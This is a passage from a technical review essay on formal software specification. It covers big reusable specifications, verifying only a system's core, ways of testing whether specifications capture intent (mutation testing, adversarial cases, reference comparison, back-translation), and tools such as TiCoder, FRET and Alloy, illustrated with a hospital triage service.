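*It's the Specification, Stupid!*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, is more hopeful. It agrees that specification is the weak point of formal verification and complains about "poorly defined standards", much as Galois does. It proposes "big specifications", precise descriptions of the components that most other software relies on, such as processor instruction sets, operating-system kernels, cryptographic libraries, databases and compilers. Engineers would write each description once and reuse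 it.

The opinion piece estimates that a coordinated effort could produce 8 to 10 of them, designed to fit together, in 100 to 120 person-years. That is 10 to 15 person-years each, compared with 20 for the seL4 proof. The estimate draws on experience with large verification projects, but the piece doesn't break it down, and such work often takes longer than expected. *3DGen* (2024) cites an earlier project that took 18 months to describe a set of network message formats in about 5,000 lines, even though the notation was designed for such formats. The opinion piece also calls writing big specifications largely a social process, and it is hard to predict how long people will take to agree. The second version of the PDF standard, for example, took more than nine years to write.

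Even if the true cost were several times higher, it would still be small next to the cost of poor-quality software in the United States, which is more than $1 trillion a year according to the piece. Work has already begun on several of these specifications, including those for the RISC-V processor design and WebAssembly, a low-level code that browsers can run.

The piece also recommends writing and checking the specification first, then generating the code from it. This would avoid some of PDF's problems, because a new system doesn't have to accept old files. Galois doubts that starting from a rigorous specification would be worth the cost for most systems. AI-written code weakens that objection somewhat by making old programs cheaper to replace. But someone still has to answer questions about situations the client has never considered.

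Almost everything on the list is infrastructure, which already has most of the five marks. Applications would benefit indirectly. If a hospital built its triage software on fully specified components, engineers could prove many statements about the database and the operating system that they now have to assume. Mismatched assumptions of this kind caused most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found. But a database that meets its specification will still store a wrong urgency level if the triage software gives it one. The proposal looks credible for infrastructure, but it doesn't offer a way to specify the triage decision itself.

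### Specifying only the core

Engineers may not need a specification of the whole system. Galois accepts that the core functions of most systems obey some formal specification, and that the difficulty lies outside them. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* argues that a full specification of a messy application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself. It recommends proofs for selected parts, with tests and programming-language types for the rest. Diminished Capacity's *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* expects large gains in reliability from verifying only the key parts. *What if the spec doesn't match the code?* argues that a verified design can be worthwhile even without a formal link to the code, because engineers then know that any remaining bugs are in the implementation.

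The triage service has a core of this kind. For example, a registered patient must stay on the list until a member of staff removes them, and every change of urgency level must be recorded with a time and a name. Both rules have all five marks, and breaking either could do serious harm. But neither rule determines whether the man with chest pain should go before the child with a fever, and deciding that order is the service's main purpose.

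Another way to get a core is to restrict the inputs, which amounts to a contract with a stronger assumption. Trail of Bits' *Two New Tools that Tame the Treachery of Files* (2019) describes an attempt to write a verified PDF parser in Coq. The proof assistant couldn't establish that the parser would always finish, because references in a malicious file can form a cycle. Endignoux and Levillain recount that the researchers got their proof by adding rules against cycles. Endignoux and Levillain's own checker similarly accepts only a restricted form of PDF, which all viewers very probably interpret in the same way. But a viewer that accepted only files passing all its checks would have refused more than 95% of their sample, or 81% after normalization. Such a restriction is impractical for a viewer meant for the general public, but workable for an archive that decides which files to take. A simplified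 version of the format, called PDF/A, exists for long-term storage.

A verified core also depends on the unverified code around it. If a registration form attaches a blood-pressure reading to the wrong patient, the core will preserve the mistake.

People may also think a partial proof covers more than it does. For the Amazon library, Galois wrote a page of 30 or 40 caveats explaining what the proofs meant. In its experience, such caveats tend to disappear as the result passes from the client's engineers to managers and then to the press office, which may announce that the system has no bugs. A hospital told that its triage software was "formally verified" could easily assume that the proof covered the order in which patients see a doctor.

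## What makes a specification correct, and how it can be tested

Even the two rules in the verified core of the triage service could be wrong. Under the first, a patient who gives up and goes home stays on the list until a staff member notices. The hospital may want this, or nobody there may have thought about it, and you can't tell which by studying the software.

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the validation of specifications the central bottleneck in getting reliable code from AI, because only the user can say whether a specification is right. One of his examples is a request to remove the duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one user expects 1, 2, 3, 4, and another expects 1, 3, 4, with the repeated number removed entirely. Engineers can specify either reading exactly and prove a program correct against it, but they need other evidence to find out which one the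 user wants.

### Soundness and completeness

Suppose somebody had a list R of every input–output pair that the user would accept, and let S be the set of pairs that the specification accepts. The specification is

sound if R ⊆ S

complete if S ⊆ R

A specification is sound if it rejects no correct output, and complete if it rejects every incorrect one. The postcondition "ensures true" is sound but far from complete, because it accepts every output. A specification that no output meets is complete but not sound, because it rejects every correct program.

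Nobody has R for an interesting program, but testers often have a sample T of pairs that they know to be good. Lahiri describes versions of both measures that need only this sample:

- The specification is sound on T if it accepts every pair (i, o) in T.
- To measure completeness on T, a tester replaces each output o with an altered output o′ and works out what share of the altered pairs the specification rejects.

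The second measure is a share because an altered output is sometimes also correct, as when two routes between two towns are equally short. Testers can compute both measures before anyone has written the program.

Lahiri illustrates them with a program that finds the common elements of two lists, a and b. GPT-4 wrote a specification for it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and expert reviewers rated it "strong". It has two clauses. One says that no number occurs twice in the result. The other is

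for every x: x ∈ result → (x ∈ a and x ∈ b)

An automatic check found that the arrow should point both ways:

for every x: x ∈ result ↔ (x ∈ a and x ∈ b)

Here is what the two versions do if a is 1, 2, 3 and b is 2, 3, 4.

| Output | One-way version | Two-way version |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 (correct) | Accepts | Accepts |
| 2, 3, 4 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2, 2, 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2 | Accepts | Rejects |
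| (empty) | Accepts | Rejects |

The one-way arrow allows a program to leave out some or all of the shared numbers. Both versions are sound on this sample, but the first scores 50% for completeness and the second 100%.

The score depends on which wrong outputs the tester tries. If the tester had tried only the outputs 2, 3, 4 and 2, 2, 3, the faulty version would also have scored 100%. In tests of Expecto, a tool that writes specifications, researchers at KAIST required a specification to reject more than half of the wrong input-output pairs. Adding one more wrong output that is easy to reject, such as 9, would take the faulty version over that threshold.

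The table also leaves open whether the result should contain 2 once or twice when both lists contain it twice. The no-repeats clause allows it only once, and a tester who assumes the same will find nothing wrong. Some tools present questions like this to the user before accepting any code.

Real bugs are a harder test than altered outputs. Lahiri reports an experiment on Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of bugs from large Java projects, in which language models wrote postconditions from descriptions of the functions. A postcondition catches a bug if the faulty code violates it and the developers' repaired code satisfies it, so the repair serves as evidence of what the developers wanted. The postconditions caught one bug in eight, including some missed by Daikon, an older tool that infers likely invariants from recorded runs. The models were from GPT-4's generation, so current ones would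 probably catch more.

### Cases designed to break programs

Specifications look better than they are when they are tested only on ordinary cases. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a precondition and a postcondition for each of 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, using the notation of Verus, a verifier for Rust. Contestants on the site can submit inputs designed to break each other's programs, called hacks. The team used these hacks to collect invalid inputs, awkward valid inputs, and wrong outputs from real programs.

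Each problem had, on average, 158 cases that the specification should accept and 76 that it should reject. A specification failed if it gave the wrong verdict on any case. The team extended Verus so that specifications, which are normally formulas for the verifier, could also run as programs on these cases.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that passed every case for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. Three open models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%. Without the cases that a specification should reject, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 77%, so almost a fifth of its specifications accepted everything they should but also accepted something they should have rejected.

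Some of the failures have little to do with intent, since the open models often wrote specifications that didn't compile. But of 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification, it could solve 153 in Python. For those 153, writing the program was easier than stating what it should do. The comparison is one-sided, because it includes only problems where the specification had failed.

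Like KAIST, Agarwal and colleagues use "sound" for what Lahiri calls "complete", and vice versa, so readers have to check the definitions before comparing scores.

The precondition needs its own tests. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a specification whose postcondition accepted every good output in the tests and rejected every bad one, but whose precondition rejected every input the program was supposed to handle. The specification scored 100% on both of the usual measures, yet any program would meet it on those inputs. The team built this case deliberately, so it doesn't show how common the mistake is.

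*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) gives a milder example that a language model actually wrote. A Java method swaps upper-case and lower-case letters and returns every other character unchanged. The model's precondition excluded valid characters such as "+". Its postcondition required only that a lower-case letter become some capital letter, so it allowed "b" to become "Q". A verifier accepted the contract because the method meets it.

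Misu and colleagues gathered 14,936 specifications for Java methods, written by two older tools and six language models and accepted by a verifier. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition. The share was about a third with two sets of prompts but only 2.6% with another. In 5.6% of cases, the model had also changed the code. When the team checked the specifications against recorded runs of each method, only 35.6% both held on most valid runs and rejected most wrong outputs.

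Their tool gives four scores, two for the precondition and two for the postcondition, so an AI agent can tell which clause to loosen or tighten. Three agents that received these scores wrote specifications that did better on tests they hadn't seen. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* takes a similar approach and links each test to one requirement in the description. Misu and colleagues take the runs from a reference program, though, so their method counts a bug in that program as correct behaviour.

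### Altering the program

Testers can also alter the program itself. If the verifier still accepts the altered program, the specification doesn't cover whatever changed. Programmers have long used this method, called *mutation testing*, to find gaps in test suites. *Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems* (Ji, 2023) applied it to the specifications of two verified codebases.

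Many gaps are intentional. For example, a specification of sorting should accept any method of sorting. Ji's tool, FAST, therefore also runs the program's ordinary tests on each altered version. The reasoning is that separate teams usually write the code, the specification and the tests, and they are unlikely to all make the same mistake.

| Verifier | Tests | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Fail | The specification omits something that people wanted |
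| Accepts | Pass | The gap is intentional, the tests have it too, or the change makes no difference |
| Rejects | Pass | The tests may have a gap |
| Rejects | Fail | Both work as they should |

The first codebase was the core of Diem, a payment system that began at Facebook, with about 2,000 lines of code and a detailed specification. FAST found 404 places where it could make a change, such as replacing a number or a comparison, and 16 altered versions still passed verification. Ji confirmed that 13 of these exposed real gaps in the specification, which now covers them.

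One of the gaps was serious. After each transaction, the program adds 1 to a sequence number in the customer's account, which prevents an attacker from submitting the same signed transaction again. When FAST changed the 1 to 0, the verifier still accepted the program, although a test failed.

The three harmless cases show why a person still has to check. In one, a rule sets a balance to zero if the withdrawal is at least as large as the balance, and otherwise subtracts the withdrawal. FAST changed "at least" to "greater than", which had no effect because both branches give zero when the two amounts are equal.

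The second codebase was s2n, Amazon's implementation of the protocol that encrypts web connections. It had 6,772 places to change, too many to try every combination, so FAST kept the altered versions that came closest to passing verification and altered them further. After 72 hours, it had found 348 that passed. Ji examined 22 of them, and 21 revealed real gaps in the specification. One of these was certain to crash if it reached a particular line, but neither verification nor the tests detected the fault. Ji looked first at versions that had failed tests, so the proportion revealing real gaps is probably lower among all 348.

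Misu and colleagues object to grading specifications by mutation scores, such as the share of altered programs that fail verification. For the letter-swapping method, the faulty contract scored 0.36, an empty one 0.09 and an exact one 0.94. The exact contract couldn't reach 1 because two of the 33 altered methods behaved just like the original. Removing the faulty precondition raised the score only from 0.36 to 0.39, so a tool relying on it would barely detect the improvement. This objection to the score is fair, but it applies much less to Ji's use of mutation, which produces a list of gaps for someone to inspect.

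A more basic limit is that the method can alter only existing code. If a payment system should warn customers about suspicious recipients but nobody programmed the warning, the method has no code to alter.

### Comparing with a reference specification

The strictest check compares a new specification with one an expert wrote. *CLEVER* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 161 small programming problems, each with a description in English and a hidden reference specification in Lean. An AI system has to write its own specification and prove that it is equivalent to the reference, then write a program and prove that the program meets the reference. The best systems at the time completed the whole task for one problem.

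*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) repeated the test with three AI agents. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a specification judged to be a valid reading of the description for 159 of the 161 problems (98.8%). This is the best result from up to three rounds of prompting. The agent judged its own specifications, and the researchers inspected its work.

Under the benchmark's own scoring, Claude Code matched the reference on only 67 problems. Much of the shortfall came from errors in the references, which the audit found in 80 cases. The benchmark's creators reviewed and accepted all of these findings. On the 80 problems with sound references, the scoring accepted 65 of Claude Code's specifications (81.3%), although 78 (97.5%) were valid.

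Of the 80 errors, 48 were mistakes in writing Lean. A typical one is using "and" instead of "if … then". For example, the requirement might be that if a list isn't empty, the result is its largest member, but the specification is written as "the list isn't empty and the result is its largest member". No result can satisfy this for an empty list, so no program can meet the specification. The remaining errors were in meaning, most often a misreading of the description, which affected 21 references.

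In the remaining 13 cases where the scoring rejected a valid specification, neither the specification nor the reference contained an error. The two were based on different readings of the description, most often about what should happen at the edge of the permitted inputs. Sosso and colleagues tried to account for these differences by asking Claude for every admissible reading of each problem where it hadn't yet matched the reference. Claude produced 290 candidates for 105 problems, and only 15 matched a reference.

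An equivalence proof can also succeed merely because no program can meet either specification. The benchmark's theorem counts two such specifications as equivalent, and this happened twice. Other collections have errors too. In *WybeCoder* (2026), most of the models tested proved that no program could meet 12 of the specifications in its version of Verina, a similar benchmark of 189 problems.

### Translating the specification back into English

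Without a reference, someone has to read the specification and compare it with what people asked for. Language models can do this, but they tend to be lenient. When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that compiled but were wrong.

In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) suspect that seeing the requirement biases a model that judges whether a specification matches it, because a model that has just read "sort a list" is more likely to find sorting in the specification. In their tool, one model therefore translates the specification into plain English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compares the translation with the requirement.

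For example, suppose the requirement is to remove the front element of an array, but the contract requires the result to equal `a[0..a.Length - 1]`. Translated into English, the contract requires the result to contain all elements except the last one. The second model then compares two English sentences, and the difference between "front" and "last" is obvious.

The team tested the tool on 3,234 pairs, each made up of a requirement and a specification. They made faulty pairs by introducing an error into either the requirement or the specification of a correct pair. They also reworded many specifications without changing their meaning, so that a judge couldn't identify faulty pairs just by detecting edits. The table gives the average of the percentage of correct pairs that the judge approved and the percentage of faulty pairs that it rejected.

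| Language | One model sees both texts | Same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | claimcheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 79.7 | 83.2 | 87.9 |
| Isabelle | 81.5 | 85.3 | 91.3 |
| Rocq | 79.6 | 83.0 | 88.0 |
| Dafny | 84.0 | 88.9 | 93.1 |

Most of the gain over the middle column comes from fewer false alarms. In Lean, the tool caught 88.4% of the faulty statements, while the single model with the list caught 95.9%. Letting the translating model see the requirement made the results worse, as the team had expected. In a variant where the judge also sees the formal text, the gain shrinks as the judge gets stronger, from up to 27 points with the weakest judge to zero with the strongest.

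Many of the faults are also cruder than real mistakes. In 285 of the 310 faulty Isabelle statements, the team negated the whole theorem. The Dafny faults are more realistic, and all 182 faulty pairs still pass verification, but the programs are textbook examples a few lines long.

### Mistakes that the specification and the check share

Two descriptions can agree because both are wrong in the same way. *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) writes each postcondition twice, once as a logical statement and once in a form that runs on test cases. A proof then shows that the two always agree on valid inputs, so the tests of the second version also apply to the first. AI judges also read the result. The tests take little enough computation to use in training. After training, a model with 27 billion parameters produced an acceptable specification within four attempts on 84.3% of problems,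 up from 14.3%.

Experts then reviewed 300 problems that had passed the tests and the judges. They found errors in 21 of them, and nine of the errors were misunderstandings that both versions of the postcondition shared. For those nine, the proof that the versions agree was valid but did not reveal the error.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes the same danger in a larger project at a German security company. AI agents wrote cryptographic and network software in SPARK, a form of the programming language Ada designed for verification. The tool GNATprove checked 49,280 proof obligations, the individual statements that a proof requires, and all of them passed.

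One component was FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key that is meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. It comes in three sizes, for secrets of 128, 192 and 256 bits. The encoding step spreads the secret over 64 numbers, so each number must hold two, three or four bits, depending on the size. The agent's code always used two, which is correct only for the smallest size.

The proofs for FrodoKEM covered only run-time errors such as overflow and reading outside an array, so they missed the wrong encoding, which causes no such error. The code also matched the official test values for the smallest size, and only the values for the larger sizes exposed the fault. A complete functional specification could have caught it, but Philipp points out that the agent could have written the same misreading of the standard into the specification and then proved that the code met that specification.

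The software for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, had a similar fault. The standard computes each session key from four items in a fixed order, and the agent swapped the second and third. Every proof obligation passed, and the initial handshake appeared to work because it doesn't use those keys. The software then failed on its first encrypted message to OpenSSH, a widely used program written by other people.

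In both cases, evidence from outside the project exposed the fault. Philipp warns that an agent that writes both the code and the tests can make the same wrong assumption in each, so the tests pass anyway. This also weakens Ji's reasoning about independent teams, since one model may now do the work of all three.

### Where the methods disagree

Each study needed some stand-in for the user, and they chose different ones.

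| Study | Evidence of what people want | When a specification counts as right |
|---|---|---|
| Lahiri | Known good input–output pairs | It accepts them and rejects altered outputs |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Contest tests and hacks | It gives the right verdict on every case |
| Misu and colleagues | Runs of a reference program | It holds on most valid runs and rejects most wrong outputs |
| Ji | The program and its tests | It rules out altered programs that fail the tests |
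| *CLEVER* | An expert's specification | A proof shows that the two are equivalent |
| Sosso and colleagues | The description, as AI agents read it | It is a defensible reading |
| Wang and colleagues | Test cases and AI judges | It passes the tests and the judges approve |
| Amster and colleagues | The written requirement | A blind translation promises the same thing |

These choices can lead to very different results for the same specifications. Sosso and colleagues report that an earlier study tested the 161 reference specifications on generated inputs and flagged 18 as defective. Their own agents compared specifications and found 80 that were faulty. Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of those 80, because a program can often meet a faulty specification, especially one that is too weak.

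Rankings can also change depending on which problems are counted. Nair and colleagues prompted one model in four ways on the Verina problems and scored how closely the structure of each result resembled the reference. One prompting method ranked second by average score but last on the 32 problems where the measure worked for all four.

For small functions, the best evidence that a specification is correct is probably a large set of test cases written by people trying to break programs, because it doesn't depend on one expert's reading or a model's opinion. An equivalence proof covers all inputs, which no set of test cases can do, but it depends on the reference being correct. The 80 faulty references suggest that experts make mistakes in specifications about as easily as programmers do in code.

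### No reference answer, no test suite and no single user

Almost all of these studies concern functions that fit on a page, and the work on larger programs measures something different. *SpecAgent* (2026) writes specifications for real C programs and counts how many other statements a verifier can prove using them. This count measures how useful the specifications are in proofs, but not whether they match what anyone wanted. *Agentic Separation Logic Specification Synthesis* describes a system that writes and validates specifications for large C++ codebases, partly from the existing code, which may be wrong.

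*AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026) comes closer to testing specifications against intent, though its specifications are in plain English, which no verifier can check. For each of 72 coding sessions at Meta in which a developer had worked with an AI agent, a model wrote a specification from the conversation and the resulting code. A second agent then rebuilt the software from the specification alone. The study scored the rebuilt versions out of 6 using tests, a list of required behaviours and an AI judge. The average was 5.06, and rose to 5.74 after the team refined the specifications. This method is good at exposing omissions, because the second agent has to guess whatever the specification leaves out. But it treats whatever the developer accepted during the session as correct, including any mistakes the developer overlooked.

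A specification for the order in which a triage service sees its patients can't be tested against a known right answer. Hospital records show whom the nurses saw first, but not what would have happened if they had seen patients in a different order. A specification that is sound on those records has to accept every choice the nurses made, including the bad ones.

Testing a specification by altering correct outputs doesn't work well either. Swapping any two numbers in a sorted list of different numbers makes the list wrong, but swapping two patients with similar symptoms in a queue may be harmless or even better. A specification that rejects every altered queue is therefore too strict. The hospital would need someone to say which swaps matter, which would mean writing most of the specification.

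A back-translation would let doctors and patients read the rules in plain English. But claimcheck finds differences between a specification and a written requirement, so it would miss a case that both omit, such as a patient who gets worse in the waiting room. Longer specifications are also harder to check by reading. A complete English description of a browser would run to thousands of sentences, and a reader would have to notice any that were missing.

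When a system has more than one user, soundness and completeness can conflict. Suppose the patients would accept the set of outcomes R₁ and the hospital's managers would accept R₂. A specification S that is sound for both groups must accept everything that either would accept, so R₁ ∪ R₂ ⊆ S. To be complete for both, it may accept only what both would accept, so S ⊆ R₁ ∩ R₂. Both conditions can hold only if R₁ = R₂, which means that the two groups agree about every case.

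If two people disagree about what the system should do, no specification is sound and complete for both, and more test cases will only reveal more of the disagreement. Before the specification can be compared with R, someone has to decide whose judgement defines R, as the PDF Association's working group did for images with two widths.

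## Tools for writing specifications, and how much research they have had

Once a hospital has decided whose judgement counts, someone has to turn that judgement into formulas. This involves five tasks: finding out what people want, writing it formally, reading and auditing the result, building large specifications from small ones, and changing specifications later. Tools exist for each task, but most handle only small or restricted cases.

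### Drawing out what people want

TiCoder, a tool from Microsoft Research, asks users questions such as whether a list of common elements should contain a repeated number once or twice. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe how it works:

1. The user describes a function in English.
2. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests, each with an input and a proposed output.
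3. TiCoder runs every test on every program.
4. It shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly and asks whether the proposed output is right.
5. It discards the programs that disagree with the answer, then picks another test.

To choose the question, TiCoder gives each test t a score. If G⁺ is the set of programs that pass the test and G⁻ the set that fail it, the score is

s(t) = min(|G⁺|, |G⁻|) / max(|G⁺|, |G⁻|)

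Suppose there are five candidate programs for the common elements.

| Test | Pass | Fail | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 give 2, 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| An empty list and 1 give an empty list | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 give 2, 2 | 2 | 3 | 2/3 |

TiCoder presents the last test to the user because either answer removes at least two candidate programs. It can't be used to check an assumption that all the candidates share, because no test of that assumption would distinguish between them.

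Fakhoury and colleagues tried this with 15 people. Each person did three short tasks, using a different assistant for each. In each task, they had to pick the one correct program out of five or say that none was correct.

| Assistant | Correct | Average time | Mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows all five programs | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| First asks whether two proposed outputs are right | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
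| First asks the user to supply the two outputs | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% is statistically significant, but the rise to 64% and the differences in time are not. Each percentage is based on at most 15 answers. In a later article, Lahiri calls the participants professional developers, but nine of the 15 were in academia.

Supplying an output was harder than judging one. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, everyone who saw the proposed answer 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. After a mistake like this, TiCoder discards every correct program. People might also have accepted 3 if the model had proposed it.

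The study shows that questions help people recognize a correct program, but not that questions help them work out what they want, because the participants already had a clear description of what the program should do. TiCoder accepts "yes", "no" and "undefined" as answers, but a nurse asked whether chest pain should go before a fever may want to answer that it depends on the patient. Galois' *Generative AI for Specifications* sketches a more flexible assistant that would propose specifications and discuss them in plain English. Galois still calls specification "a fundamentally human activity", because it starts with asking what a system should do.

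### Writing it formally

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets engineers write requirements in restricted English and translates them into temporal logic. Each requirement must name a component and a response, joined by the word "shall". Engineers can also add a mode of operation, a condition, a timing and a probability.

In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) used FRET for a robot that helps people get dressed. They started with 146 requirements, written in English, from an analysis of what could go wrong. Here are four of them in simplified form.

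| English requirement | Condition | Timing or probability | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once after losing track of the user | Upon losing track | Immediately | Robot has stopped |
| Take corrective action in a timely manner | Upon needing correction | Within 30 seconds | Correction applied |
| Detect possible collisions with high accuracy | Whenever a collision is possible | Immediately, with probability at least 0.9 | Collision detected |
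| Finish only after dressing the user correctly | None | Before the task counts as complete | Correct dressing performed |

An expert who had run dressing experiments in a laboratory supplied the numbers. They make vague phrases testable, but choosing them also means deciding how much risk to accept. The third requirement, for example, allows the robot to miss one possible collision in ten.

FRET translates the first requirement into a formula equivalent to

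(lost → stopped) ∧ □((¬lost ∧ ○lost) → ○stopped)

where ○ means "at the next moment". The robot must be stopped at the moment when it loses track of the user, but this formula doesn't require it to stay stopped. If no other requirement forbids it, the robot could pause for a moment and then carry on without knowing where the user is. With "whenever" instead of "upon", the formula would be □(lost → stopped), and the robot would have to stay still until it found the user again. Most readers of English would hardly notice the difference between the two words.

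In the last row, "correct dressing performed" is a single true-or-false variable. FRET doesn't require a definition of what it means for a sleeve to be on correctly, so someone still has to write the designation, the informal rule for recognizing this in the world.

The 146 requirements became 117 distinct formal ones. Many of the merged requirements really were duplicates, because the same response can deal with several hazards. But in one case, the translation merged a requirement to listen for the user's speech while the robot plays audio with one to stop the audio when the user speaks. The resulting formal sentence covers only stopping the audio. The work took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with the expert to clear up ambiguities.

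Translation can also lengthen a set of requirements. In *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025), 14 English requirements for an aircraft engine controller became 42 after discussions with the industrial partner and a study of its test cases. According to *FRETting about Requirements* (2021), the partner found the restricted English "much more clear" than the original. But FRET has no way to write "for every", so the hospital's rule that every registered patient stays on the list would need a workaround or a separate requirement for each patient. Engineers who want to use a theorem prover must also translate FRET's requirements by hand.

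*3DGen* describes a system that produces verified code from English documents, for one narrow kind of software. It takes RFCs, the documents that define internet protocols, and specifies the format of a protocol's messages in a small language called 3D. Another tool turns the specification into C code, with a proof that the code accepts exactly the messages the specification allows.

Three GPT-4 agents share the work. One reads the RFC, one writes the specification, and one runs the tools and reports errors. A solver generates test messages that cover the branches of a draft specification. Wireshark, a widely used program for analysing network traffic, then labels each message as valid or invalid. The agents revise the specification until it agrees with these labels, up to a limit of 15 revisions.

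The researchers tried 20 formats, including TCP, IPv4 and DHCP, with five attempts at each. The system matched Wireshark's labels for nine. For the other 11, Wireshark accepted messages that the RFC rules out. For example, the RFC for RTP, which carries audio and video, sets the version number to 2, but Wireshark also accepted other versions. The system produced at least one passing specification for every format only after two of the researchers read the RFCs and corrected the labels by hand.

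Experts had already written 3D specifications for seven of the formats, and the comparison exposed errors in three of them. But in two cases the AI's specification agreed with Wireshark and still lacked a constraint that the experts had included. Like DaeDaLus, the language designed for PDF, 3D describes only data formats. This restriction helps the method because it makes it practical for a solver to analyse every specification, but it also means that 3D cannot express other kinds of requirement, such as when a robot should stop.

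### Reading and auditing

Stack Overflow's *The right amount of spec for agentic development* (2026) argues that people who have AI agents write code from a specification often skip the laborious step of reviewing the specification. A banking example from IBM shows why that step matters. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, Farchi (2026) had an AI write a contract for money transfers in Z, a notation based on sets and logic. A proof showed that no transfer changes the total amount of money in the bank. But the contract didn't require the sender to own the account the money came from. The proof didn't expose this gap, because stealing money leaves the total unchanged. Farchi found it by reading the contract.

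The corrected contract still doesn't require the two accounts to be different. Suppose a customer transfers 30 from an account holding 100 to the same account. A program that reads both balances and then writes both new ones would first write 70 and then 130, creating 30 from nothing. The proof assumes two different accounts, so it doesn't cover this case. Farchi also recommends checking the total while the program runs, which would catch the fault if anyone tried such a transfer.

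Software can do part of the audit. *Specification* (Rozier, 2016) describes several automatic checks, such as whether at least one behaviour satisfies a formula and whether part of the formula makes no difference. For instance, the warehouse robot's rule about answering calls is true but useless if a mistake in the model means that nobody can call the robot. These checks find contradictions and rules that are trivially true, but they wouldn't have found the missing condition about ownership.

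The Alloy Analyzer helps people check whether a specification means what they intended. A user writes rules in Alloy, a notation for objects and the relations between them, and the Analyzer draws small examples that obey the rules or break them. If a hospital's rules didn't limit each patient to one urgency level, the Analyzer might draw a patient with two.

The evidence on whether such drawings help is mixed. In *Assessing the impact of hints in learning formal specification*, Cunha, Macedo and colleagues (2024) tested them on 85 computing students who used Alloy4Fun, a website for learning Alloy. The students spent ten minutes with a one-page guide, then had up to five minutes to correct each of 12 faulty specifications. One group received no hints. The others saw either the exact location of the error, a drawing of a case that the specification got wrong, or an English description of what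 the faulty specification meant.

Only the exact location improved the students' performance. A week later, when everyone wrote specifications without hints, no group did significantly better than the others. The researchers had picked the drawings by hand and labelled them, so poor examples probably don't explain why the drawings didn't help. The result may not apply to experienced engineers, but it is a reason for caution about tools that rely on pictures or back-translations to expose mistakes. An exact location is also the hardest of the three hints to provide, because the tool must have the correct specification or be able to work out a repair.

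Examples may be more useful before people start writing. *Right or Wrong* (2024) cites a study in which beginners understood a requirement better after seeing a few valid and invalid cases.

The form of a specification also affects how well people understand it. Shahar Maoz of Tel Aviv University reported an experiment in which 181 people answered questions about 59 logical formulas. The changes that helped most included removing negations and using fewer operators. He and a colleague then wrote a program that simplifies formulas, and in a second experiment, with 57 people, it improved comprehension. Simpler formulas are easier to read, but readers still have to notice if one is missing.

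### Building large specifications from small ones

FRET can check whether some program could satisfy all the requirements, whatever happens around it. For the dressing robot, it found a conflict among three requirements. One required the robot to confirm a command immediately whenever there was ambiguity or risk. The other two required it to use more than one kind of signal before confirming if the spoken command was incomplete or drowned out by background noise. Chakraborty and colleagues rewrote the first requirement but did not report whether this removed the conflict.

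The check also did not account for probabilities, ran out of time on several groups of requirements and crashed on one. The team checked each category of requirements separately, so a conflict between a safety requirement and a communication requirement could have gone unnoticed.

Amazon Web Services has to combine specifications on a much larger scale. Since 2011, its engineers have used TLA+, a notation for describing how the parts of a system can interact, to find design errors before anyone writes the code. Other teams prove properties of individual components, such as the encryption library s2n. Amazon's coding tool Kiro helps developers write specifications through conversation. A working group at the 2025 seminar that Chechik and colleagues organized named Kiro among the promising approaches.

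Michael Whalen of Amazon, who had described the "grand challenge" of specifying many services together, took part in the seminar's working group on large specifications. One difficulty the group identified is that engineers may prove a property of a component's code, while everyone else relies on a simpler description of its interface. If the code doesn't match that description exactly, a proof about the whole system rests on a slightly false statement.

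Large specifications themselves need a lot of checking. Pamela Zave has written an Alloy model of how computer networks are organized, and 62% of its text is there only to validate the rest. She would like to divide the model into separate views, but has no tool that supports this.

The best way to organize the work isn't obvious either. Maoz and Jan Oliver Ringert compared two methods in a case study where people wrote temporal specifications from which software would generate a program, and each method had benefits that a large project would want. Dividing the specification into modules made planning and debugging easier and led to fewer specifications that no program could meet. Adding one requirement at a time felt more natural to the writers and made it easier to validate their work as they went.

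### Changing a specification

Lahiri points out that most programming consists of changing existing software. A specification for a change has to describe both what should be different and what should stay the same.

Some changes are easy because the existing guarantee still applies. When Farchi added scheduled and repeated payments to the bank's service, the program grew from 106 lines to 265, but the proof about the total amount of money remained valid because each scheduled payment is an ordinary transfer that happens later. Charging a fee would require changing the theorem, perhaps to include the account that receives the fees, because if the sender pays 31 and the recipient gets 30, the customers' total falls by 1.

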